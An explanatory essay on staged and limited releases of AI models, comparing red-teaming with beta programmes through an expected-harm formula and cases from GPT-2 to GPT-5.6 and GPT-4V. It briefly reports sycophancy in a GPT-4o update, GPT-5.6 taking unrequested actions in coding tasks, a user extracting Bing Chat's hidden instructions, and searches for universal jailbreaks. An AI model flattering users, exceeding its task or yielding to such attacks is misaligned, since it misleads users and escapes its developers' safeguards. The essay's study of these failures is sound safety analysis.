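# Staged releases and beta programmes for observing how people really use AI models

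## What red-teaming and limited releases can each show

A staged release is a planned sequence of releases of an AI model or product, each wider than the last, with a decision between stages. Software companies have long run beta programmes to discover how people outside the company use a product in ways its makers did not think of, and developers of chatbots and AI agents stage their releases for much the same reason. They would rather discover these uses with a thousand users than with a hundred million. Every stage before the last is a limited release, in which the developer chooses the users or caps their number. A limited release may be called an alpha, beta, pilot, research preview or, as with OpenAI's image-reading model GPT-4V in 2023, early access. The users admitted at one stage form a cohort. The last stage is general availability, when any eligible customer can use the product.

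A single model can have both a broad and a limited release. Fried reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but kept its full capabilities for a limited group of testers.

### The usual order of testing

Most testing happens before any outsider gets access. An evaluation is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule, such as a thousand questions that a developer runs on every new version. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) defines it provisionally as structured testing for flaws, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's help, but reports that the field has no consensus on the scope of the practice or how to assess it. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, writing from Microsoft's red team in *Lessons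 From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), say that fixed test sets make models easy to compare, while red-teaming takes far more human effort but can find kinds of harm for which nobody has yet written a test.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the order in which the company tests updates to the model behind ChatGPT. Staff run evaluations of skills such as mathematics and coding, and in-house experts spend time talking to the candidate model in what they call "vibe checks". Safety evaluations follow, with internal and external red-teaming for frontier models and risky new product features. After these checks, the company runs an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions and compares the outcomes. A small number of users get the new version, and OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns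 of use. If the results look good, OpenAI releases the update to everyone.

Before any user has access to a new model, a developer can use it to replay recorded conversations, a technique called deployment simulation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, puts a stage of internal deployment between research and external deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use exposed failures that the company's evaluations had not captured, and that the company paused access as a result.

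Other organisations start red-teaming late. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), eleven practitioners described red-teaming that began only after the software was built, and four said it sometimes came just before public release. Starting that late leaves a red team little time to look beyond obvious problems.

### Expected harm

To compare what the methods contribute, it helps to write down what a developer would like to know. Let $N$ be the number of times people use the system, and sort those uses into kinds, numbered by $k$. Then

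$$H = N \sum_k p_k \, f_k \, s_k$$

where $H$ is the expected harm, $p_k$ is the share of uses that are of kind $k$, $f_k$ is the probability that the model fails in such a use, and $s_k$ is how bad the failure is on average. The middle of the formula comes from software engineering. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the standard version, in which an assessor takes each demand that users might place on a system, notes whether the system fails on it, and adds up the frequencies of the demands that fail. Severity then enters as it does in the definition of risk that NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses: a composite of how probable an event is and how large its consequences are.

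Red-teamers estimate $f_k$ and $s_k$ for the kinds of use they pick. Even $f_k$ takes some effort to estimate, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that after finding a prompt that produces a harmful result, they may not know how likely it is to do so again. Repeating the prompt helps. To probe an image generator for gender bias, they wrote prompts that didn't specify gender (such as for a secretary or a boss), sent each one 50 times and counted who appeared in the pictures. Fifty runs give a fair idea of $f_k$ for that prompt, but they don't show how many customers will ask for a picture of a secretary.

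That number is $p_k$, and a limited release can supply it, at least for the cohort. It can also add terms to the sum, when users make a kind of request that nobody had listed. How well it measures $f_k$ depends on whether anyone can recognise the failure. For example, OpenAI reported that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model then in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and launched on the strength of the user data. It began rolling back to the earlier version three days after completing the launch. The test users presumably encountered the failures too, but did not rate them as failures.

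Software engineers have argued over this division for decades, under the names "debug testing" (hunting for faults) and "operational testing" (running the program on the inputs it will receive in use and waiting for it to fail). Adams's study of nine large IBM products, which Zhao describes, shows why frequency matters. About a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2, ten times as many. A tester who judged the work by the number of bugs removed would therefore prefer the less useful fix.

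In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) used a mathematical model to compare testing that hunts for faults with operational testing, which tries to reproduce ordinary use. They asked which leaves the more reliable program once engineers have fixed every failure it exposed, and found cases in which each does better. Fault-hunting does well if the testers guess correctly where the faults lie, and operational testing does well if the test inputs resemble later use. As they say in a footnote, their model weighs a bug only by how often it causes failure and ignores the consequences, which amounts to setting every $s_k$ in the formula above to the same value. This may be tolerable for a payroll program, but it leaves out most of the case for red-teaming a system that can either misquote a date or help somebody commit a serious crime.

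### A worked example with two kinds of use

A hypothetical chatbot handles ten million conversations a month, and only two kinds of use can go wrong. In the first, users seek help with a serious crime. These attempts are very rare, but the model provides help in one in five of them, and each time it does causes 10,000 units of harm. In the second, users ask for a summary of a document. These requests make up 5% of conversations. The model gets a date wrong in 2% of them, and each error causes one unit of harm.

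The table uses two possible definitions of "very rare". The last row shows what a limited release of 10,000 conversations would catch if its users behaved like the later public.

| | Attack, if 1 conversation in 1 million | Attack, if 1 conversation in 10 million | Wrong date in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses per month | 10 | 1 | 500,000 |
| Failure rate | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Failures per month | 2 | 0.2 | 10,000 |
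| Harm per failure | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Harm per month | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected failures in the trial | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 10 |

A red team would rank the attack first, because it works one time in five, the result is terrible, and quite possibly nobody on the team has tested document summaries. The staff who run the trial would rank the summaries first, because they have about ten wrong dates on file and almost certainly no attacks. The red team's ranking is right if attacks come once in a million conversations, and the trial staff's is right if they come once in ten million. Each group would keep its ranking in either case, so neither ranking is reliable on its own.

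By combining the red team's failure rate and severity figures with the trial's summary figures, the developer can calculate that the two risks are equal at one attack in every two million conversations. Ten thousand conversations are too few to show whether attacks are more or less frequent than that, so the developer would have to look at production traffic (the requests that real users send to a released system) from an earlier product, or make an informed guess. The severity figure is also a guess, and if it were a quarter as large, the wrong dates would do more harm in both scenarios.

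Zhao describes a more general form of this fix. Testers can try failure-prone cases far more often than users would, if they then weight each result by how common the case is in real use. A limited release can provide some of those weights. An important limitation here is that weighting can't account for a kind of use the testers never tried, because there is no result to weight.

### Where the methods overlap

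The division between red-teamers who attack a model and trial users who use it innocently is not strict. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their team also plays benign users who run into failures by accident, and that harmful content is probably worse when it reaches somebody who was not looking for it. In one operation, the team played people in distress, including one who spoke of self-harm, in long conversations with a chatbot. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes public red-teaming, in which ordinary people with no training in attacks look for failures that experts might not anticipate, for example across cultures and languages.

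Limited releases can also produce the kind of findings expected from red-teaming. Within days of the limited preview of Microsoft's Bing Chat in February 2023, a student had got the chatbot to print its hidden instructions. Some limited releases are meant for experts from the start, so it is useful to ask of any programme who decides what people type. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to build evaluations and demonstrate dangerous capabilities on unreleased models, and described this as no replacement for red-teaming. Although this was a limited release, OpenAI could learn very little about $p_k$ from it because the researchers chose what to try.

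Schwartz and colleagues propose using red-teaming to identify failures and field testing, which observes people in regular use, to determine their extent. According to NIST, field testing can show what content people were actually exposed to, and whether, how often and for whom an interaction did good or harm. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe a NIST pilot that used fixed prompts, red-teaming and field testing on seven applications submitted by five organisations. The three tasks were discussing a television series without spoilers, planning a meal and planning a trip. Because NIST told the field testers what to use the applications for, they were not a cohort in a real release.

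NIST published risk scores for three example applications, on a scale where 10 is worst.

| | Trip planner | TV spoilers | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

A different method gave the highest score for each application. NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each is a different application and task, but comparing methods within a column is also less reliable than it looks. Each human-tested score averages the labels that trained annotators gave the conversations and the testers' own answers to a questionnaire. On the annotators' labels alone, red-teaming scored higher than field testing for all three applications. The questionnaire put field testing ahead of red-teaming for the television application. Field testers gave that application middling marks for helpfulness,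 completeness and satisfaction, while their risk score for whether it had revealed spoilers was zero. NIST did not put those questions to the red-teamers, whom it had told to break the application's rules. The pilot therefore suggests that ordinary users notice a different sort of problem, namely dull or incomplete answers, but it is weak evidence that they notice more problems.

### The question and its price

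Almost any limited release will correct somebody's idea of how common different uses are, because red-teamers do not measure that. Finding a failure that no red-teamer had seen is a stronger result, but it is harder to interpret because the red team may not have looked for it. Some of the testers in *Organization Matters* worked from lists of sensitive keywords and looked only for those, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* notes that most testing is still in English. If a trial with Spanish speakers exposes a fault that an English-speaking red team overlooked, a better red team might have caught it more cheaply, so one needs to know what the red team tried before crediting the trial.

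A limited release takes money and time, and Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that people commonly see work of this kind as slow and resource-intensive compared with running a benchmark. It can also harm users, and other people through them. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary on the 2025 episode, argues that an alpha is for many purposes already a release, and that a developer should not run one unless it would be willing to release the product generally. In the example of the invented chatbot, this rule seems too strict for mild errors and about right for severe ones. Ten wrong dates in 10,000 beta conversations cause ten units of harm, compared with 10,000 units a month after full release. But if one determined attacker gets into the cohort and makes one attempt, the expected harm from that conversation alone is 2,000 units.

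## Deciding whether to limit a release, and for what purpose

Whether a limited release is worthwhile depends on what the developer wants from it. Some developers have wanted time to research misuse, some have wanted to learn what people would do with the model, and others have wanted defenders to fix their software before attackers had the same tools. In one recent case, a government asked for the limit. The purpose determines who gets access, and therefore how much the developer can learn about ordinary use.

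Zach Stein-Perlman notes in *Staged release* that the term has become vaguer over the years. It can mean releasing a weaker version first, admitting only a few users at first, or holding back some functions, such as fine-tuning (further training of the model on a user's own data). Six releases illustrate these approaches.

| Release | First users | Main purpose | Opened fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Anyone, but only the smallest version | Time for research on misuse | November 2019 |
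| GPT-3, June 2020 | Approved applicants | Learning about misuse | November 2021 |
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | People from a waitlist | Learning about misuse | September 2022 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 50 organisations | Head start for defenders | Still restricted in October 2026 |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June 2026 | About 20 organisations | US government's request | 9 July 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September 2026 | Vetted defenders | Head start for defenders | 13 October 2026 |

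The stages of early releases lasted months, but GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon each went from limited release to general availability in thirteen days. That is long enough to collect complaints about blocked requests but probably too short to see what people do once they are used to a model.

### GPT-2: time for research

GPT-2 was a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but held back the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. OpenAI released four versions of increasing size, measured in parameters (the numbers a model learns in training): 124 million in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. According to the OpenAI report that Stein-Perlman quotes, it also published sample outputs from all four versions in May, so that others could train people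 and software to spot machine-written text before the strongest model was out.

Much of the research in these nine months was about readers. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text, and the average scores out of ten were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the largest. The score rose much less between the last two versions than between the first two, which gave some reassurance about releasing the largest. OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse and built a detector that recognised the largest model's text about 95% of the time.

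OpenAI could learn little about what people did with GPT-2, because those who downloaded it ran it on their own computers. The company saw neither their prompts nor the results, and could look for misuse only in what people published or discussed.

The delay also gave less protection than it seemed to. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter replica, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. From then on anyone could get a model of that size, although OpenAI didn't release its own until November.

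### GPT-3 and DALL-E 2: learning from approved users

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the model on its own servers. Customers applied to join a private beta and sent their requests through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. This let OpenAI monitor the requests and cut off customers who broke its rules.

OpenAI had expected disinformation to be a main danger, particularly campaigns to influence public opinion. In a March 2022 retrospective, it reported stopping hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Red-teaming could not have shown how many people wanted to use the model for these purposes. The retrospective also covers a few months after the waitlist ended, so not all of these findings can be attributed to the limited release.

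OpenAI opened DALL-E 2, an image generator, to people from a waitlist in April 2022, and by mid-May they had made over three million images. OpenAI said that fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible breaches of its rules, and that human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags. Even if users had downloaded or shared every image, that would be at most about 1,500 flags and 450 confirmed breaches. Staff can read 450 cases one by one, which is useful while a company is still working out its rules.

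Early users also flagged biased pictures. In July, OpenAI changed the system so that prompts that left race and gender open, such as a request for a firefighter, produced more varied people. OpenAI already knew about this kind of bias. Its account of the model's risks, published when the preview began, had shown it in pictures of lawyers and flight attendants. The users supplied more examples and helped OpenAI judge the fix. In September, after improving its filters, OpenAI relaxed a ban on uploading pictures with realistic faces. It dropped the waitlist later that month.

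### Project Glasswing and Gemini 4 Argon: a head start for defenders

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software. These organisations maintain software that much of the internet and other infrastructure depends on. Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It wanted the partners to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model.

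By then the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, where it rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these and judged 1,587 to be real. They judged only 1,094 to be as serious as the model had estimated, so it had overrated about three in ten of the real flaws.

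The flaws proved easier to find than to fix. Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, about an estimated 530 high or critical flaws, and they had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. A red team would have been unlikely to discover this effect of the model's use, because the people under strain were receiving what the model's users produced, not using the model themselves.

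On 2 June 2026, Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new group included organisations in power, water and healthcare, which the first cohort had covered poorly. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate programme for security professionals to create three tiers of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). Tiers like these need not lead to general availability, so it would be a mistake to wait for such a programme to finish as a beta would. OpenAI similarly plans to reserve Astra's full capabilities for a limited group.

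Sources disagree about whether the head start worked. An online post titled *Proposal* argues that Glasswing has already succeeded and should be the model for a standard release process. The security company VulnCheck is much less impressed. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from 9 November, counted 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported, of which 7,349 were public and 217 were marked as fixed. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave Anthropic's own figures of 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, with 629 confirmed as patched.

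The totals count different things, but even by Anthropic's figures, about one in eight had a confirmed patch. That is a poor result for the open-source part of a programme meant to repair software before attackers can exploit it. But partners' repairs to their own code may never appear in a count of Anthropic's reports. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model. From these numbers, I think a head start helps organisations with paid staff far more than it helps volunteers.

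Google followed a similar plan with Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* offers governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services early access so they can build defences before new threats arrive. eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that on 30 September Google released Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts and said it would gather their feedback before a wider release. According to Google, early testers had already used Argon to find a hospital software flaw that exposed personal information and that other advanced models had missed.

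*Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that these defenders received Argon without its guardrails against cyber misuse. That makes sense for people who need to study attacks, but it meant their use could not show Google whether the guardrails would get in the way of everyone else. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced wider access, for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. In the Gemini app, it went to people with a paid subscription, according to *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026). By the end of the month, Google was repeating the process with its next model, Carbon, which would again go to vetted defenders first, according to *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026).

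### GPT-5.6: a government's request

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, of which Sol is the most capable. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict it at first to a small set of government-approved partners. A source told Axios that the government had intervened because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability and wanted to be sure of OpenAI's safeguards. Officials were also still setting up the testing process from President Trump's executive order of 2 June, under which developers can voluntarily let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before public release.

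OpenAI agreed, but said in its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and others. It accepted the limit as a short-term step towards broad release within weeks.

It is not clear how free OpenAI was to refuse. Fortune (2026) noted that the company called its situation voluntary, unlike that of Anthropic, which had just withdrawn two models under a government order. In July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" after tests by a centre in the Department of Commerce. A White House official, also quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), replied that companies need no such permission and decide for themselves when to release a model. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company can feel bound by a request that has no legal force.

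OpenAI also had its own purpose for the preview. It had strengthened its safeguards and warned that they might sometimes block or delay legitimate work, particularly in fields such as cybersecurity, where defence and attack can look alike at first. It said it would use the preview to test whether legitimate users could still complete their normal work "reliably and efficiently", and that their feedback would help it reduce needless blocks.

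A limited release is a good way to investigate this question, but this cohort was poorly suited to it. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported roughly 20 approved customers. For the previous model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI had collected feedback on real use from nearly 200 early-access partners. OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* says the preview excluded ChatGPT and individual consumers and had no public waitlist. Membership of OpenAI's programme for verified security professionals did not grant access either, although such professionals are among the most likely to have legitimate requests blocked.

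OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) with the general release on 9 July. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's testing, risks and safeguards.) In the opening summary, OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It acknowledges that they can cause friction for harmless users and offers an option to retry a prompt on a less capable model. The summary does not include a count of how often customers in the preview experienced this friction.

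Without that count, the tenfold increase is hard to interpret. "Potentially harmful" activity includes some legitimate security work, so the extra blocks could have fallen mostly on attackers or mostly on researchers. To tell which, we need the false alarm rate, the share of legitimate requests that a safeguard wrongly blocks or flags. The card does give a related figure from a fixed test set, where Sol avoided needlessly refusing harmless biology requests 98.9% of the time, compared with 91.7% for GPT-5.5. But that test covers only the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model, not the separate classifiers and monitors that can also block an answer in the finished product, so it doesn't show what customers experienced.

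### What must hold for staging to work

A developer who finds a problem in a limited release has to be able to act on it. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it, even after a public launch. In June 2026 Anthropic took its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within days of releasing them, after the government barred foreign nationals from using them. Withdrawal does not undo what people have already done with a model or delete the text and code they have saved.

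The developer also has to be able to see how people use the model. This is harder when the customers are organisations, because a company that builds its own product on OpenAI's API may have thousands of users behind one account. OpenAI lets such customers attach an identifier to each person's requests, which makes it possible to trace a pattern of misuse to one individual. Without identifiers, the developer may find it hard to tell one persistent attacker from many curious people.

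Finally, limiting access prevents little harm if the people whom the developer turns away can get an equivalent model elsewhere. In the notation used earlier for expected harm, suppose that everyone who is kept out turns to the best alternative, and let $g_k$ be the probability that this alternative fails in the same way in a use of kind $k$. Then the harm that the limit prevents is

$$\Delta H = N \sum_k p_k \, (f_k - g_k) \, s_k$$

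where $N$ now counts only the uses that the limit displaces. Take the invented chatbot, which helps with 20% of the ten criminal attempts it gets each month. A developer might think that keeping these attempts out would prevent all 20,000 units of monthly harm. If a free model would help 15% of the time, it would prevent only 5,000. If the free model is just as helpful to criminals, the limit prevents nothing, while legitimate users still have to wait.

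Critics of the government's action against Anthropic made essentially this argument. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, told reporters that he had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and found no risks that were absent from other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. If so, $f_k - g_k$ was close to zero for the dangerous uses. The gap was wider at first with Mythos Preview, but on 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. At the early end of that range, in December 2026, most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had found still had no confirmed patch.

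Downloadable weights fail the first two of these tests by design. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy can run it without the developer's knowledge, keep it for good and change it. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, note that downloading a model spares people the enormous cost of the original training, and argue that cheaper and easier fine-tuning may increase the dangers. A model can therefore become more capable after its release. When Meta published the weights of its largest Llama 3 model in July 2024, the model did not reason at length before answering. By early 2025, people could cheaply train such models to do so with a public set of just 1,000 worked examples.

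A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can still stage the release in two ways. It can publish smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and use what it learns from each to decide whether to publish the next, though it can't withdraw a version once it's out. Or it can start with a limited release on its own servers and publish the weights only at the end. The second way seems much better to me for observing users, because the developer sees their actual requests and can still decide not to publish the weights. It would also have to offer fine-tuning during the hosted stage, or it would learn nothing about fine-tuning, the use that most distinguishes downloadable models from hosted ones.

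### Is staging superfluous?

Stein-Perlman doubts that staging the release of a hosted model matters very much for preventing misuse by people outside the company. He argues that a new model is rarely much more capable than those already available, so there is little need to make the jump more gradual. He adds that staging would contribute almost nothing if the company did everything else well: finding dangerous capabilities before release, leaving a margin in case it had underestimated them, making its safeguards hard to defeat and monitoring use for abuse.

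He thinks staging will matter more once a fairly small advance could enable catastrophic misuse, and that it matters more if companies are bad at assessing risk or preventing abuse. His impression was that no company was yet doing everything else very well. A reply to his post adds that a small advance is not reassuring if the model has weaknesses that somewhat broader testing would expose.

Events in 2026 weakened the premise about small jumps. Mozilla made 271 fixes with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had made in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Differences between the two versions of Firefox, and perhaps a harder search the second time, are unlikely to explain the whole increase. GPT-5.6 is a less clear case. OpenAI described Sol as a "step function better" than GPT-5.5, while the commentator thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, judged it a substantial improvement that still fell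 short of Mythos. Sol was therefore a large step for OpenAI's customers but a smaller one, if any, for the few organisations in Glasswing.

The premise about other safety work is weaker. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours, a measure of computing time on AI chips, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that defeat a model's safeguards across many prohibited requests. The best one it found succeeded on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and on none after OpenAI fixed the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, then tested the safeguards. It found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and it expects further testing to find more. The institute could see the exact wording of the safeguards' rules and get instant feedback on what they flagged, so a real attacker would presumably need longer. Even so, OpenAI's other safety work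 is not strong enough to justify skipping a stage.

The preview did not necessarily make up for the weakness. The institute found the jailbreaks by attacking the model, which some 20 trusted customers with account managers had no reason to do. But the delay did provide time. Four private red-teaming organisations tested the model for more than a month from 3 June, overlapping with the preview, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before the launch. A company could have gained the same time by postponing the release altogether, but its customers would have had to wait and it would have learned nothing from them.

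The argument also leaves aside a good deal of unintended harm. The sycophantic GPT-4o update was a small change with large effects, and nobody measuring dangerous capabilities would have chosen it for a cautious release. GPT-5.6 has a milder problem of this kind. In OpenAI's tests of coding tasks, it did things the user had not asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. How much this bothers people depends on what they have asked it to do and what it can access on their computers, so finding out requires observing ordinary users.

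Stein-Perlman tentatively recommends first releasing frontier models without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding (software that lets a model carry out long tasks). Alternatively, a company could give fuller access to trusted users, or to a group of untrusted users small enough to monitor closely, provided that it actually monitors them. Glasswing, the GPT-5.6 preview and the first stage of Argon all chose trusted users. A small, closely monitored group of untrusted users would be riskier, but would give a much better indication of what the public will do.

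## What limited releases have revealed about real use

Four limited releases between 2023 and 2025 had users much more like the general public than the trusted organisations that first tried Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4V, Microsoft previewed a chatbot in its Bing search engine, OpenAI opened its video app Sora by invitation, and Anthropic piloted an extension that lets its model Claude operate the Chrome browser. The companies had also red-teamed all four products, so we can check whether the red teams had already found what the users found.

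| Release | Who had access | How long the limit lasted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers, growing to 16,000, plus a separate group of over 1,000 | March to September 2023 |
| Bing chat | People from a waitlist, in over 169 countries | From February 2023, with wider access in May |
| Sora 2 | People with invitations, in the US and Canada | 30 September to 29 October 2025 |
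| Claude for Chrome | 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan | 26 August to 24 November 2025, then wider in steps |

### GPT-4V: describing pictures for blind people

OpenAI finished training GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that reads images, in 2022. It let the first outsiders use the model in March 2023 and released it broadly that September. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) covers both the early users and the red-teamers, so this is the best of the four cases for comparing the two groups.

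Most of the early users came through Be My Eyes, an organisation whose app lets blind people call a sighted volunteer for help with everyday tasks. It worked with OpenAI to develop Be My AI, which uses GPT-4V to describe photos from the user's phone. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested it from March to early August. By September the group had grown to 16,000 and was requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. Be My Eyes' *Announcing ‘Be My AI’* (2023) gives a higher total of over 19,000 testers.

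Be My Eyes collected examples of how testers used the model. They used it to read the cooking directions on a box of popcorn and the buttons on a washing machine, put outfits together, check their makeup, look for things they had dropped on the floor and make sure the light was off before bed. One used it to describe photos that her family posted in group chats without explanation. Few red-teamers would think to test whether a model can tell that a bedroom light is off, and those who did would not know how often people ask.

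The testers also found that the model made basic mistakes. One reported that it had "very confidently" described an item that was not on the menu. Such complaints probably understate the problem, because a blind user can't check the menu by sight and learns of the error only if a waiter or a friend corrects it, or if something goes wrong later.

OpenAI said that hallucinations (details a model makes up) and other errors became noticeably rarer and less severe during the test. Testers noticed that the model got better at reading text in pictures. But OpenAI did not publish the share of descriptions that were wrong at the start or end of the test. At 25,000 descriptions a day, an error rate of 1% would mean 250 wrong descriptions daily.

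Be My Eyes dealt with the remaining errors mainly through warnings. It told users not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street, and never to use it in place of a white cane or guide dog. Users could also leave the AI session and ask a volunteer to check a description. Be My Eyes still suggested using the tool to read restaurant menus. That seems reasonable, since a mistake there usually leads only to a disappointing meal, and the allergen warning addresses the more serious risk to diners with allergies.

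Testers complained that the model would not describe faces. They repeatedly asked for descriptions of people they met, people in social media posts and themselves, which sighted people get by looking around or in a mirror. OpenAI restricted these descriptions because analysing faces raises privacy, legal and bias problems. The version it launched refuses to identify people in pictures or state sensitive traits such as age and race. In OpenAI's tests, the model refused over 98% of requests to identify someone.

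Those tests counted a refusal as a success, but many blind testers saw it as a gap in the product, and Be My Eyes received "many impassioned comments" about it. One tester described how much it had meant to get descriptions of family members, including some who had died. OpenAI responded that it was designing a way for Be My AI to describe faces without naming anyone. It left open whether its rules should make allowances for blind people.

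### The developer alpha

OpenAI ran a separate three-month alpha with over 1,000 testers. It sampled their production traffic from July and August 2023 to learn how they used the model to identify people, get medical advice and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. In 20% of the sampled prompts, users wanted a general explanation or description of an image. On closer analysis, OpenAI found people asking for diagnoses, treatment recommendations and advice on taking medication. It also found several privacy problems.

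OpenAI gives "who is this?" as an example of a general question. The question is harmless if the picture is a cartoon, but if the picture shows somebody on a train, it is a request to identify a stranger. Sorting the prompts by wording alone would class both as harmless, which is why OpenAI needed the closer analysis.

OpenAI published the 20% figure but no figures for the three uses it had set out to study. It gave $p_k$, in the earlier notation for expected harm, for one of the mildest kinds of use but not for the kinds that could do the most damage. Readers learn that people asked GPT-4V about their medication, but not whether this was one prompt in ten or one in ten thousand.

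### What the red team found in the same model

OpenAI's outside red-teamers tested the model on scientific images, medical advice, stereotypes, disinformation and hateful content, and looked for weaknesses in how it handles pictures. Their findings partly match those of the early users.

| Subject | Early users | Red-teamers |
|---|---|---|
| Confident errors | An invented item on a menu | False statements about scientific images, made with authority |
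| Medicine | Requests for diagnoses, treatments and medication advice | Inconsistent readings of medical scans, including mistakes about left and right |
| People in pictures | A strong wish for descriptions of faces | Stereotyped guesses about people |
| Hate groups | Nothing published | Songs or poems praising hate figures and groups |
| Order of pictures | Nothing published | Advice that changed with the order of the pictures |

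They overlap most on medical advice. Medically trained red-teamers tested the model as both laypeople and professionals might use it. It sometimes answered the same question correctly and sometimes incorrectly. It could also mistake the left side of a scan for the right, because scans conventionally show the patient facing the viewer. OpenAI concluded that the model was not fit for any medical function.

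The alpha traffic showed that people would ask the model medical questions anyway. A tester who uploaded a scan would have had little chance of noticing a left-right mistake, so the traffic alone could not have shown how dangerous the answers were. The red team must have foreseen the demand, since it tested a layperson's questions. The alpha therefore confirmed a risk that the experts already had in mind. Its main contribution could have been to measure how common the questions were, but OpenAI did not publish that figure.

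Both groups also encountered confident errors. When red-teamers gave the model scientific diagrams, it sometimes merged two neighbouring labels into a term that does not exist, or overlooked mathematical symbols. The invented menu item looks like a similar error in everyday use.

Other faults would be hard for an ordinary user to notice. Red-teamers showed the model a set of state flags and asked which state to move to. They tried both orders and found that the model favoured whichever flag came first. Somebody who uploads the flags once gets a plausible answer and has no reason to complain, so the fault could go unreported even in a long trial with many users.

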